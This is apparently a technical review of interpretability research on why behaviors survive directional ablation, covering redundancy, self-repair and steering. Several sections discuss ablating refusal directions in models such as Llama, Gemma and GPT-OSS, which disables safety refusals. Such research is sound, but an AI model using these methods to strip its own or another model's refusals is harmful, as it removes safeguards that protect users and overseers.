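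*Kernelized Concept Erasure* measured how strongly word embeddings associated male and female names with science and the arts. Erasure lowered the association score from 1.56 to about 0.74, and the linear eraser lowered it as much as the nonlinear ones did. A neural network could still recover gender almost perfectly afterward, but the remaining gender information made no visible difference to the stereotyped associations.

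Successful linear erasure is just as easy to misread. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), erasure reduced the detection of correct answers to chance in five models. This result is close to what the theorem guarantees, so it doesn't show whether the models needed the erased information to produce their answers.

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, provides the closest thing to direct evidence that a safety-related behavior is encoded nonlinearly. A learned nonlinear edit could control refusal where a linear edit trained in the same way could not. This suggests that part of the representation is nonlinear, although a flexible edit may also influence refusal in ways the model doesn't normally use. More importantly, ordinary linear ablation also suppressed refusal in these models, so the experiment does not show a behavior surviving linear ablation because it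 is encoded nonlinearly.

Where single-direction ablation has failed, researchers have mostly proposed linear explanations. Srivastav attributes the incomplete removal of language to redundancy and to the several dimensions language occupies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that the subspaces researchers use to remove language don't contain all the information about it. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% but removed a smaller share of mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The researchers attribute the difference to mistaken refusals occupying more linear components.

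*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studies image models that learn a series of tasks and seem to forget earlier ones. A nonlinear map recovered the lost representations no better than a linear map did, and often slightly worse. These models were trained further rather than ablated, so the comparison is loose, and the result shows only that hidden information is sometimes linear even when researchers look for a more complicated encoding.

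Evidence may be lacking partly because few researchers have looked for it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) noted that most work on the causes of model behavior used linear representations, and that nonlinear features had received little study. To make a convincing case, researchers would need to erase the linear information at every layer, refitting each edit in sequence, and show that the behavior survives on new prompts. They would then need to show that removing the remaining nonlinear information stops the behavior without similar damage to the rest of the model. No one appears to have published such a demonstration for any behavior that has survived directional ablation.

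## The view that redundant pathways carry the behavior

A behavior can also survive ablation without any unusual encoding if the model carries the same information along more than one pathway. These redundant copies exist before anyone edits the model, and they can sit in different layers, token positions, attention heads or learned features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, reviews evidence that when a model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time. Each draws on a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the model's own reasoning, and blocking one would leave the others working.

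### Two routes to one behavior

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output. In one version, C is active if either A or B is active. In the other, C is active only if both are. Removing a component here means replacing its activation with one from a prompt that doesn't produce the behavior.

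| Edit | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Behavior continues | Behavior stops |
| Remove A and B | Behavior stops | Behavior stops |
| Remove A and B, then restore A | Behavior returns | Behavior stays absent |

If either route is enough to produce the behavior, removing components one at a time makes both look unnecessary, and only the restoration test detects them. However, restoration misses both components when the circuit needs them together. It also doesn't show that a component is the only one that would work, a point that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes about many published claims to have found "the" mechanism.

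Directional ablation can disable more redundant pathways than removing a single model component, because it affects everything that writes along the direction. Suppose an early layer and a late layer each write 3r, and the model refuses when the final component along r exceeds 2. Projecting out r at every layer removes both copies, and refusal stops. Now suppose the late layer writes 3s instead, where s is perpendicular to r, and the model refuses if the component along either r or s exceeds 2. Removing r everywhere leaves 3s, so the model still refuses. Redundancy can therefore preserve a behavior after full ablation only if another pathway does not use the deleted direction.

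*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case where redundant copies of a feature share a direction. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words, but ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Removing the matching direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Ablating the single unit had little effect because many other units carried the same feature.

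Copies of this kind can't explain why Llama still asked some clarifying questions, because Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at all 80 layers. A second route would have had to use a different direction. The models in which Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal evidently had no strong route of that kind, at least without a system prompt.

### How common spare routes are

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundant pathways in how LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B recall facts. A typical prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only a chosen set of layers process Merkel's name and, in the layers between them, substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough to recall the fact.

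They then searched for another set of layers that could complete the task later in the network, and found one for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. In LLaMA, these alternative sets averaged 9.5 layers and ended around layer 14, while the original sets averaged 5.9 layers and ended around layer 5.

This is good evidence that models can compute the same fact in more than one way, but weaker evidence that they normally do. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the undisturbed model uses the later routes, which might be remnants of training. The two sets of layers could also overlap, since the second only had to differ from the first in at least one layer. If they share a necessary layer, an edit there could still break both.

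Attention heads can be redundant too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights to find groups of heads that work together on continuing repeated text, including some that tests of single heads miss. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is animate, but found no effective replacement in what was left. The best candidate scored 0.0004 on a measure where the original circuits had scored at least 0.85.

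A removal test can miss a route even when researchers know that the model uses it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes models whose modules communicate through a shared channel. The researchers added a bypass and, during training, set the channel to zero on half of the examples. When they zeroed the channel in the two trained models, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers, so the channel looked barely necessary. When they filled it with content from a different input, the models lost 96 and 84. The models were still using the channel but had learned to answer when it was zero. Ordinary models are not trained this way, but directional ablation also sets a component to zero and could miss a route for a similar reason.

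### Sycophancy that is easy to add and hard to remove

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, use redundancy to explain a sharp contrast between the effects of adding and removing directions. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure to agree, using a system prompt to assign it a warm, ingratiating, conflict-avoidant or neutral persona. They subtracted the neutral activation from the activation under each other persona in the same situation to isolate the shift that persona caused. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of that shift.

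Adding eight of these directions to neutral activations recovered 0.98 of the behavioral shift for the ingratiating persona, 0.86 for the warm persona and 0.40 for the conflict-avoidant persona. The results for the warm and conflict-avoidant personas varied widely between situations, with standard deviations of about 2.3.

To test removal, the researchers projected out up to 32 directions at one layer, at the last token of the prompt only. They scored the result as

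(D_edit − D_random) / (D_zero − D_random)

Here D measures how far an edit moves the model's next-token probabilities (its KL divergence from the unedited model). D_random is the value of D when random directions are removed, and D_zero is its value when the layer's whole output is set to zero. The score stayed below 0.07 for every persona at every layer tested.

Jain and colleagues attribute this to shared geometry. The three personas push activations in nearly the same main direction and differ only along directions that account for less of the variation. In their interpretation, the directions they found summarize the behavior compactly, but the model represents the behavior redundantly and doesn't depend on those directions. Shared geometry would explain why general sycophancy remains after removing what is distinctive about one persona. It explains less here, because the leading directions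 of each persona's shift should have included the shared one.

The score also doesn't mean that sycophancy fell by less than 7%, because its denominator is the effect of zeroing a whole layer, which disrupts far more than sycophancy. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of the score that complete success would produce. Near the end of the network, the warm persona's next-token probabilities differed from the neutral ones by only 0.11. Removing ten attention heads changed them by 0.070, reported as 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a layer, so zeroing a layer must have changed them by about 1.6. An edit that turned the warm persona's prediction into the neutral one would then score about 0.11/1.6, or 7%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each persona.

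| Persona | Shift recovered by adding directions | Score for removing them | Estimated score if the persona's effect vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| Ingratiating | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.40 | 0.012 | 0.01 |

The estimates combine separate analyses, so they could be very inaccurate. If they are roughly right, removal may have worked about as well as it could for two of the three personas, at least on the next token. The ingratiating persona's low score is partly due to the choice of directions, since finding them with a different method raised the score to 0.068.

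Even if much of the behavior did survive, the edit was narrow enough that later layers could still use the persona's instructions in the prompt, as with instructed refusal. At the main layer studied, removing the top ten directions left a classifier near chance at distinguishing the three personas, with 29 to 41% accuracy when guessing would give 33%. Any surviving behavior therefore probably drew on other layers or token positions, and might have used the same directions there.

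Jain and colleagues also describe some pairs of attention heads as redundant because removing both had only 16 to 28% of the summed effects of removing each alone. If either head were enough, as in the two-route example, removing one would do little and removing both would do a lot. In one pair, the separate effects added up to 0.019 and the joint effect was 0.004, so removing at least one of the heads alone had a larger effect than removing both. This looks more like heads that partly cancel each other than like backups.

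### Refusal across layers and features

An informal study posted to an online forum concludes that Llama-3.1-8B carries refusal redundantly across layers. Its author first removed one layer's direction at every layer, following Arditi and colleagues. The second test removed each layer's own direction at that layer, and the third did the same but skipped the layer that had mattered most in single-layer tests. After each edit, a keyword test found refusals in no more than 3 of 100 replies to harmful requests. The author took this to mean that no single layer is necessary.

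But skipping a layer shows only that the edit works without that layer. If neighboring layers use similar directions, the next projection can remove whatever the skipped layer wrote, so the result would look the same even if that layer were the only source of refusal. All three edits also brought refusal close to zero, leaving little room for a difference between them. Removing the single direction everywhere caused the largest drop in a finer score based on the model's next-token predictions. That fits one shared direction at least as well as separate copies. The study covered only one model, and its keyword test sometimes counted compliant replies as refusals.

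Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B is much harder to remove. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating a direction from the end of the prompt stopped 4% of refusals while keeping the text coherent. A direction from the end of the model's written reasoning stopped none. A direction averaged over the reasoning stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. The paper calls refusal in this model distributed, which could mean that the model writes the same signal several times or divides it among many directions.

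Some features connected with refusal become active only after an edit. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of SAE latents whose removal stopped Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from refusing. Many latents in these sets were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, including 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Leaving the inactive latents out of the edit reduced the share of prompts on which it worked from 70% to 43% in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that suppressing the active latents had activated others that could take over.

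This is less convincing for Llama, because about 74% of the dormant latents became active on the fixed tokens that surround every request, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. A transformer of this type passes information only forward, so activity at the first token can't depend on the request that follows. The latents there were responding to the edit rather than to harmful content, and removing them too may have helped by limiting the disturbance. In Gemma, the activity was more spread out. Turning the latents up made that model describe meditation as harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it, so they could at least influence refusal. Because the dormant latents were inactive before the edit, they are closer to compensation triggered by ablation than to redundancy as defined here.

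### Behavior that returns while the edit stays in place

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether controlling selected SAE latents removes every route to a behavior. They held the latents at fixed values, which suppressed the behavior, then used optimization to find a small addition to the residual stream that would restore it. They required this addition to leave the selected latents nearly unchanged, so it could not simply undo the edit.

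The optimizer usually succeeded. It restored 90 of 91 answers that the edit had made wrong in a test of biology knowledge, and all 37 in the names task that Dahiya and Blondin also used. In the refusal experiment, the edit made Gemma-2B refuse requests it had previously answered. The optimizer ended the refusal in 23 of 24 cases, but only 15 of the new replies resembled the original ones, and some of the others may have been incoherent.

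An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the behavior returned almost entirely through the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Adding back only that part of the optimizer's change ended 23 of the 24 refusals, while adding back the part expressed in the other latents ended 2. Holding more latents fixed didn't stop the behavior from returning, although the replies became less like the originals when the set of fixed latents was very large.

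The experiment shows that the chosen latents were not a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that the model had been using a second route, because the optimizer was given a known target on each prompt and could have supplied the missing signal itself. Steering can likewise produce behavior that the model would not otherwise have shown. Running the same search for answers that the unedited model never gave would show how much of the recovery comes from the optimizer. Cui and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic that needs full access to the model's internals, and they don't claim that it can reverse every SAE edit.

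### Redundancy or several directions

In a multi-dimensional code, each direction carries part of the signal and later layers combine the parts, whereas with redundancy each route carries enough to produce the behavior on its own. Two full copies along perpendicular directions also occupy a two-dimensional subspace, and ablating that subspace removes both, so the two ideas overlap. Researchers can distinguish them by removing all the pieces and then restoring one. A redundant copy restores the whole behavior on the same prompt, while one part of a divided code restores only some of it, or none.

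Most of the evidence comes from experiments that only remove directions, and their results fit both accounts. Labunets found that varied refusal openings can make refusal harder to ablate, but this variety could either create extra copies of the signal or spread one signal more widely. Jain and colleagues also added directions to a neutral run, which resembles restoration. But they removed directions at only one token and layer, so they can't distinguish copies along the same directions at other tokens or layers from extra directions at the same token and layer.

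Removing a larger subspace doesn't show whether redundant pathways carry the behavior either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Removing one concept's direction preserved all 42 of the model's correct answers, while removing ten directions during a single pass preserved only 6. Any copies in other passes were evidently not enough to preserve the rest. But the ten directions could have held ten parts of one code or several complete copies. The researchers also chose the ten because together they best reconstructed the activation, so removing them may have removed much else that the answers depended on.

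Hochman and colleagues come closest to the restoration test. They replaced the activations outside one route with misleading ones and found that the model could still produce the answer through that route. But they tested factual recall, and a trained habit such as refusing or flattering may not have similar spare routes.

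## The view that the network compensates after removal

When researchers ablate a component of a network, later components can change what they contribute and partly restore the lost output, which can preserve the behavior. This is called self-repair. It differs from duplication already present before the ablation because the lost output would not recover if the later components kept producing exactly what they did before.

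### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 Small, on the same name-completion task that Dahiya and Blondin used. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three did not ruin the model's answers, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the effect in logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The unedited model scored the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name, and ablating the three name movers changed that margin by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

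Such heads are hard to find in advance because, in the unedited model, a head that does nothing until the name movers are gone can look the same as one that never matters. Gong and colleagues ablated each head once with the name movers working and once without them, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the unedited model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to disrupt the model equally, the ranking did no better than chance. The backups were evidently responding to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

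*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behavior in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In one example, ablating layer 18 this way caused layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. The repair was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, but even there, changes in later layers restored only about 70% of the lost score.

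Some of that recovery came from MLPs near the end of the network. In the unedited model, these MLPs lowered the score of the token the model was about to choose. After the ablation they lowered it less, which raised the score without any component taking over the removed function.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. But Chinchilla 7B has backups even though its developers trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might occasionally break components, with an effect similar to that of dropout.

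### Measuring the repair

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much that output alone raises the score of the correct next token. This is the component's direct effect, and it leaves out any influence on later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares it with what happens when the component is gone:

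self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the removed contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but ablating the same head could do almost no damage on one token and a great deal on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

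### Normalization and erasure

One source of self-repair is a routine rescaling step. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then for a head with no other components after it,

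change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens examined when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

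Across many layers, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating. They also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, normalization offsets 38% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the repair.

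The second mechanism explains the late MLPs in Chinchilla. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the formula gives 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

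A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases tested, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Small changes in many other neurons canceled out, so an overall percentage for anti-erasure would not be meaningful.

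Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer improves a running guess at the next token, and that several heads can do the same job. The first head to do the job also signals that it is done, so if that head is removed, a later one does the job instead. One piece of evidence is that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. Another is that they copy names on the naming task when researchers give them the stream that the name movers normally read. But some common types of head show no obvious self-repair, so the hypothesis probably doesn't describe the whole network.

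### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have one main explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only the states before and after removal, so it can't show whether a later component switched on or had been opposing the removed signal all along. They therefore changed the signal gradually.

Their models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the correct label.

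Suppose a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2, which overshoots the partner's value. On the false statement, the same edit gives 2(0 − 4)/(2 − 6) = 2, which strengthens the normal signal. Zero is an arbitrary reference point here for the same reason Marshall and colleagues gave for refusal.

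Other kinds of ablation also leave the dose uncontrolled. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average gives a dose of about 0 over a balanced set of statements, but the dose can be large on a pair whose two activations are close together. In one case its magnitude reached 5.1. Replacing the activation with one from a random statement gives a dose of roughly 1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Some of the noise that earlier studies reported could come from these uncontrolled doses.

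At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much individual later units contributed to the verdict. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the preference for the correct verdict fell. Call that amount E. It is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that E approximately follows

E = own + γλ

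Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a negative γ are counterweights, because a stronger core signal shifts their contribution further against the correct verdict, while units with a positive γ are relays that pass the signal on.

*When Removing a Single Direction Fails to Remove a Learned Behavior* tests 81 units downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". The slope γ is reliably different from zero in 68 of them and negative in 52 of those, so the core is already driving these 52 against the correct verdict before any ablation. A few of the 52 still support the verdict overall. One unit in Mistral, for example, contributes 0.302 on its own and has a slope of −0.083, which gives 0.219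 in the unedited model. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be different among units not chosen for their vocabulary.

### One neuron at several doses

A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B is an example of this pattern. The table shows its contribution on true statements as the researchers changed both of Qwen's core neurons. The fitted line is E = −1.78 − 1.16λ.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Contribution on the fitted line |
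|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | 2.93 | 1.71 |
| −5 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| −7 | 4.08 | 6.35 |

In the unedited model, the neuron strongly opposes the correct answer. Giving it the activation from the false partner raises Qwen's preference for "true" by 2.86. At a dose of 0, its contribution on the fitted line is −1.78. Removing the core's signal makes the neuron 1.16 less harmful to the correct answer. A researcher who compared only the two states could record this change as 1.16 of compensation, although the neuron still opposes the correct answer, just less strongly.

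At doses below −1, the core carries an exaggerated version of the opposite signal. The neuron then pushes back toward the original verdict, but its response levels off, so the line no longer fits. Ahmad and colleagues apply the law only to doses between −1 and 1.

Even in that range, the line is an approximation. The figure of 68 includes every unit with a reliable slope, whether or not its response is straight. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where it explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. The results show a smooth, nearly linear response, but not that a straight line describes it best. Smoothness still matters because a component that switched on only after a large loss would stay flat at first and then rise.

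Two further results suggest that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. The slopes tended to be larger where the core's output weights aligned with the unit's input weights, and researchers can check this alignment without running the model. The same units also responded in the base models, which have had no instruction training.

Normalization explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling preserves the sign of a contribution, so normalization couldn't turn one that opposes the verdict into one that supports it. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% is compatible with this result, because deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping one activation for another may not. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their limit does not apply to deletion.

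### Active repair or released opposition

Active repair and released opposition are two explanations for the same recovery. In active repair, an idle component starts working because another has failed. In released opposition, a component that had been subtracting from the output in response to a signal subtracts less when the signal is gone.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2 Small, where researchers had first found backups. They varied the output of two of the name movers and examined the ten heads from the known circuit that lie in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and earlier work had labeled five of these as backups. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13. Most of the response therefore came from this head suppressing less, with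 much smaller changes in the supposed backups.

Opposition of this kind is common in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that, on ordinary text, a layer's contribution to the residual stream partly reversed the previous layer's in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. The pattern developed during pretraining, so ablation did not create it. The paper suggests that this helps explain why steering often takes such large pushes, since the next layer may undo part of each push.

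However, GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the original backup heads. The pattern also appeared mainly between neighboring layers, whereas in the Chinchilla example the compensating attention layer came two layers later.

The strongest evidence for active repair comes from a freezing experiment. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the heads their method had identified at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, so the changes in those heads had been preserving the answer. But released opposition would produce the same result, because freezing a suppressor at its normal output maintains the suppression.

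The two accounts can both be correct about the same head. Suppose a head's own contribution is 0.3 and its slope is −0.3. In the unedited model, these cancel and the head appears dormant. Once the signal is gone, the head contributes 0.3. Gong and colleagues' method would identify it as a backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight.

A head that acted as a switch would prove active repair. It would contribute nothing while the signal weakened moderately, then turn on once the loss was large enough. Gong and colleagues compared only two states, which is too few to detect a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found mostly gradual responses, but they studied true-or-false verdicts and ten heads in one small model, and they acknowledge that switches may exist elsewhere. For the units tested so far, released opposition is the simpler explanation because it requires no mechanism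 for detecting damage.

### What changes when the target is a direction

All these experiments intervened on components such as heads, layers and neurons. When a head is removed, a backup component can replace it by writing along the same direction. Directional ablation at every layer would delete the backup's output along that direction too, so any compensation would have to use other directions, as with redundant pathways.

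A network could in principle compensate after a direction is removed. Suppose a model refuses when its components along two perpendicular directions, r and s, add up to more than 2. One layer writes 3 along r, and another writes 2.5 along s. A later layer reads the component along r and partly offsets it by writing −0.5 times that amount along s.

| State of the model | Along r | Along s | Total | Refuses? |
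|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 4 | Yes |
| r removed, counterweight free to respond | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| r removed, counterweight frozen at −1.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 1 | No |

Removing r everywhere also removes the counterweight's input, so the component along s rises from 1 to 2.5 and the model still refuses. The original value of 1 would not have been enough. Freezing the counterweight distinguishes this compensation from a full duplicate along s, because a duplicate would have kept the model refusing in the last row too.

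Normalization can also compensate along other directions. If r accounts for a fraction f of the stream's squared length, removing r makes normalization multiply the remaining components by an extra factor of about 1/√(1 − f). This factor is 1.02 for f = 0.04 and 1.12 for f = 0.2. At the end of the network, the rescaling changes all the scores by the same proportion, so it can't by itself change which token the model ranks first. Earlier in the network it could have a larger effect, because attention and MLP blocks do not respond linearly to their inputs.

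After an edit at a single layer, later layers can also compensate by writing more along r itself than they did before. Only the increase counts as compensation, so if they wrote 3 before the edit and write 5 after it, the compensation is 2. The refusal rates from Che and Li's single-site edit don't show whether this happened.

Direct tests of compensation after a direction is removed at every layer are hard to find. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that standing counterweights might explain why some refusals survive ablation. To test this, researchers would need to show that activity along other directions increases after the ablation, and that the behavior stops when they prevent the increase.

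The closest evidence is mixed. Prakash and colleagues found initially dormant SAE latents, which are consistent with compensation, though more convincingly in Gemma than in Llama. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one rather than strengthening it. In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, any compensation was usually too weak to preserve refusal.

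Compensation might explain why Llama 3.3 70B still asked clarifying questions after full ablation. But the ablated direction may have been imprecise, or a second route may already have been strong enough to produce the questions, and Jalal-Kamali's comparison of the replies can't rule out either explanation. The 70% recovery in Chinchilla doesn't help estimate the size of the compensation either, because it measures the score of a single token, and a model can recover most of a score without its reply changing.

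Released opposition could also account for a reversal, which most of the other views cannot easily explain. When Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the duplication direction, the score difference in favor of the correct name fell by about 0.11 per unit at small doses and 0.08 per unit at the largest. The response was nearly linear but began to level off, much like the Qwen neuron's. A later component that read the direction and suppressed the repeated name would produce this pattern, because subtracting the direction would weaken the suppression. A direction that lowered the repeated name's score directly would also produce it. Telling the two apart would require tracing which later components changed.

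## The view that a direction can steer a behavior the model produces by other means

The direction may never have contributed much to the behavior, although the explanations so far assume that it did. Researchers often choose a direction partly because adding it produces the behavior, but adding a large amount of it can do this through computations the model doesn't normally use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that steering may bypass the computation that would ordinarily have created the feature. In that case, successful steering would not reliably predict whether removing the direction will remove the behavior.

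Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. An input x sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs, although changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the effect of editing each unit when x = 4.

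| Direction edited | Tracks the input? | Change in output from adding 5 | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| Second unit | No | +10 | 4 |
| Third unit | Yes | +5 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | Yes | +7.1 | 0 |

Steering the dormant unit has twice the effect of steering the unit that does the work, yet ablating it changes nothing.

The mixture is more troubling because it passes all three tests. It tracks the input through the first unit and affects the output through the second. Projecting it out turns (4, 0, 4) into (2, −2, 4), which gives an output of zero even though the third unit keeps its normal value. So a successful ablation can also mislead if it works by pushing a dormant unit to a value that no real input produces.

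Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task. They trained a direction inside one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, then copied its value between sentences with opposite orders. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Copying the whole layer's activations increased the preference by 8%, so the layer as a whole was not carrying the information. Such illusions arise easily inside an MLP because its output matrix ignores many of the dimensions, at least three quarters of them in this case. They argue that the residual stream, where most directional ablation takes place, is less prone to these illusions.

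Steering can also have a larger effect than ablation when there is no dormant route. Suppose the output changes by s for each unit of movement along r. Adding αr changes the output by αs, while ablation changes it by −(r·h)s. If the natural component r·h is 5 and α is 100, steering has 20 times the effect of ablation, although both act through the same route.

### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims that researchers make about a feature, which may be a direction, an SAE latent or a set of latents. Association means that the feature tracks a concept. Control means that editing the feature changes a behavior, and it is the only one of the four claims that a steering experiment tests. Sufficiency means that the feature's natural value is enough to reproduce the behavior, and use means that the model's own computation depends on the feature.

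To test sufficiency and use, they pair an input c₁, on which they expect the behavior, with a similar input c₀, on which they expect less of it. In their main experiments, c₁ asks about a film, song, city or athlete the model doesn't know, c₀ asks about one it does know, and the behavior is abstention, or giving no answer. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the average rate of abstention on input c when the feature has value z. The natural contrast is

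Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the unknown-entity value into the known-entity question, and removal does the reverse. Both scores are fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

This kind of removal sets the feature to a value from a real input instead of zero, which avoids the arbitrary reference point that Marshall and colleagues criticized.

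A third test, downstream rescue, begins with an edit earlier in the network that weakens both the feature and the behavior. The researchers then restore only the feature, with the earlier edit still in place. If Y_U is the rate after the first edit and Y_R the rate after restoration, then

rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Installation tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior. To measure how much the model uses a feature, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue effects, since either test alone can miss a feature that the model uses.

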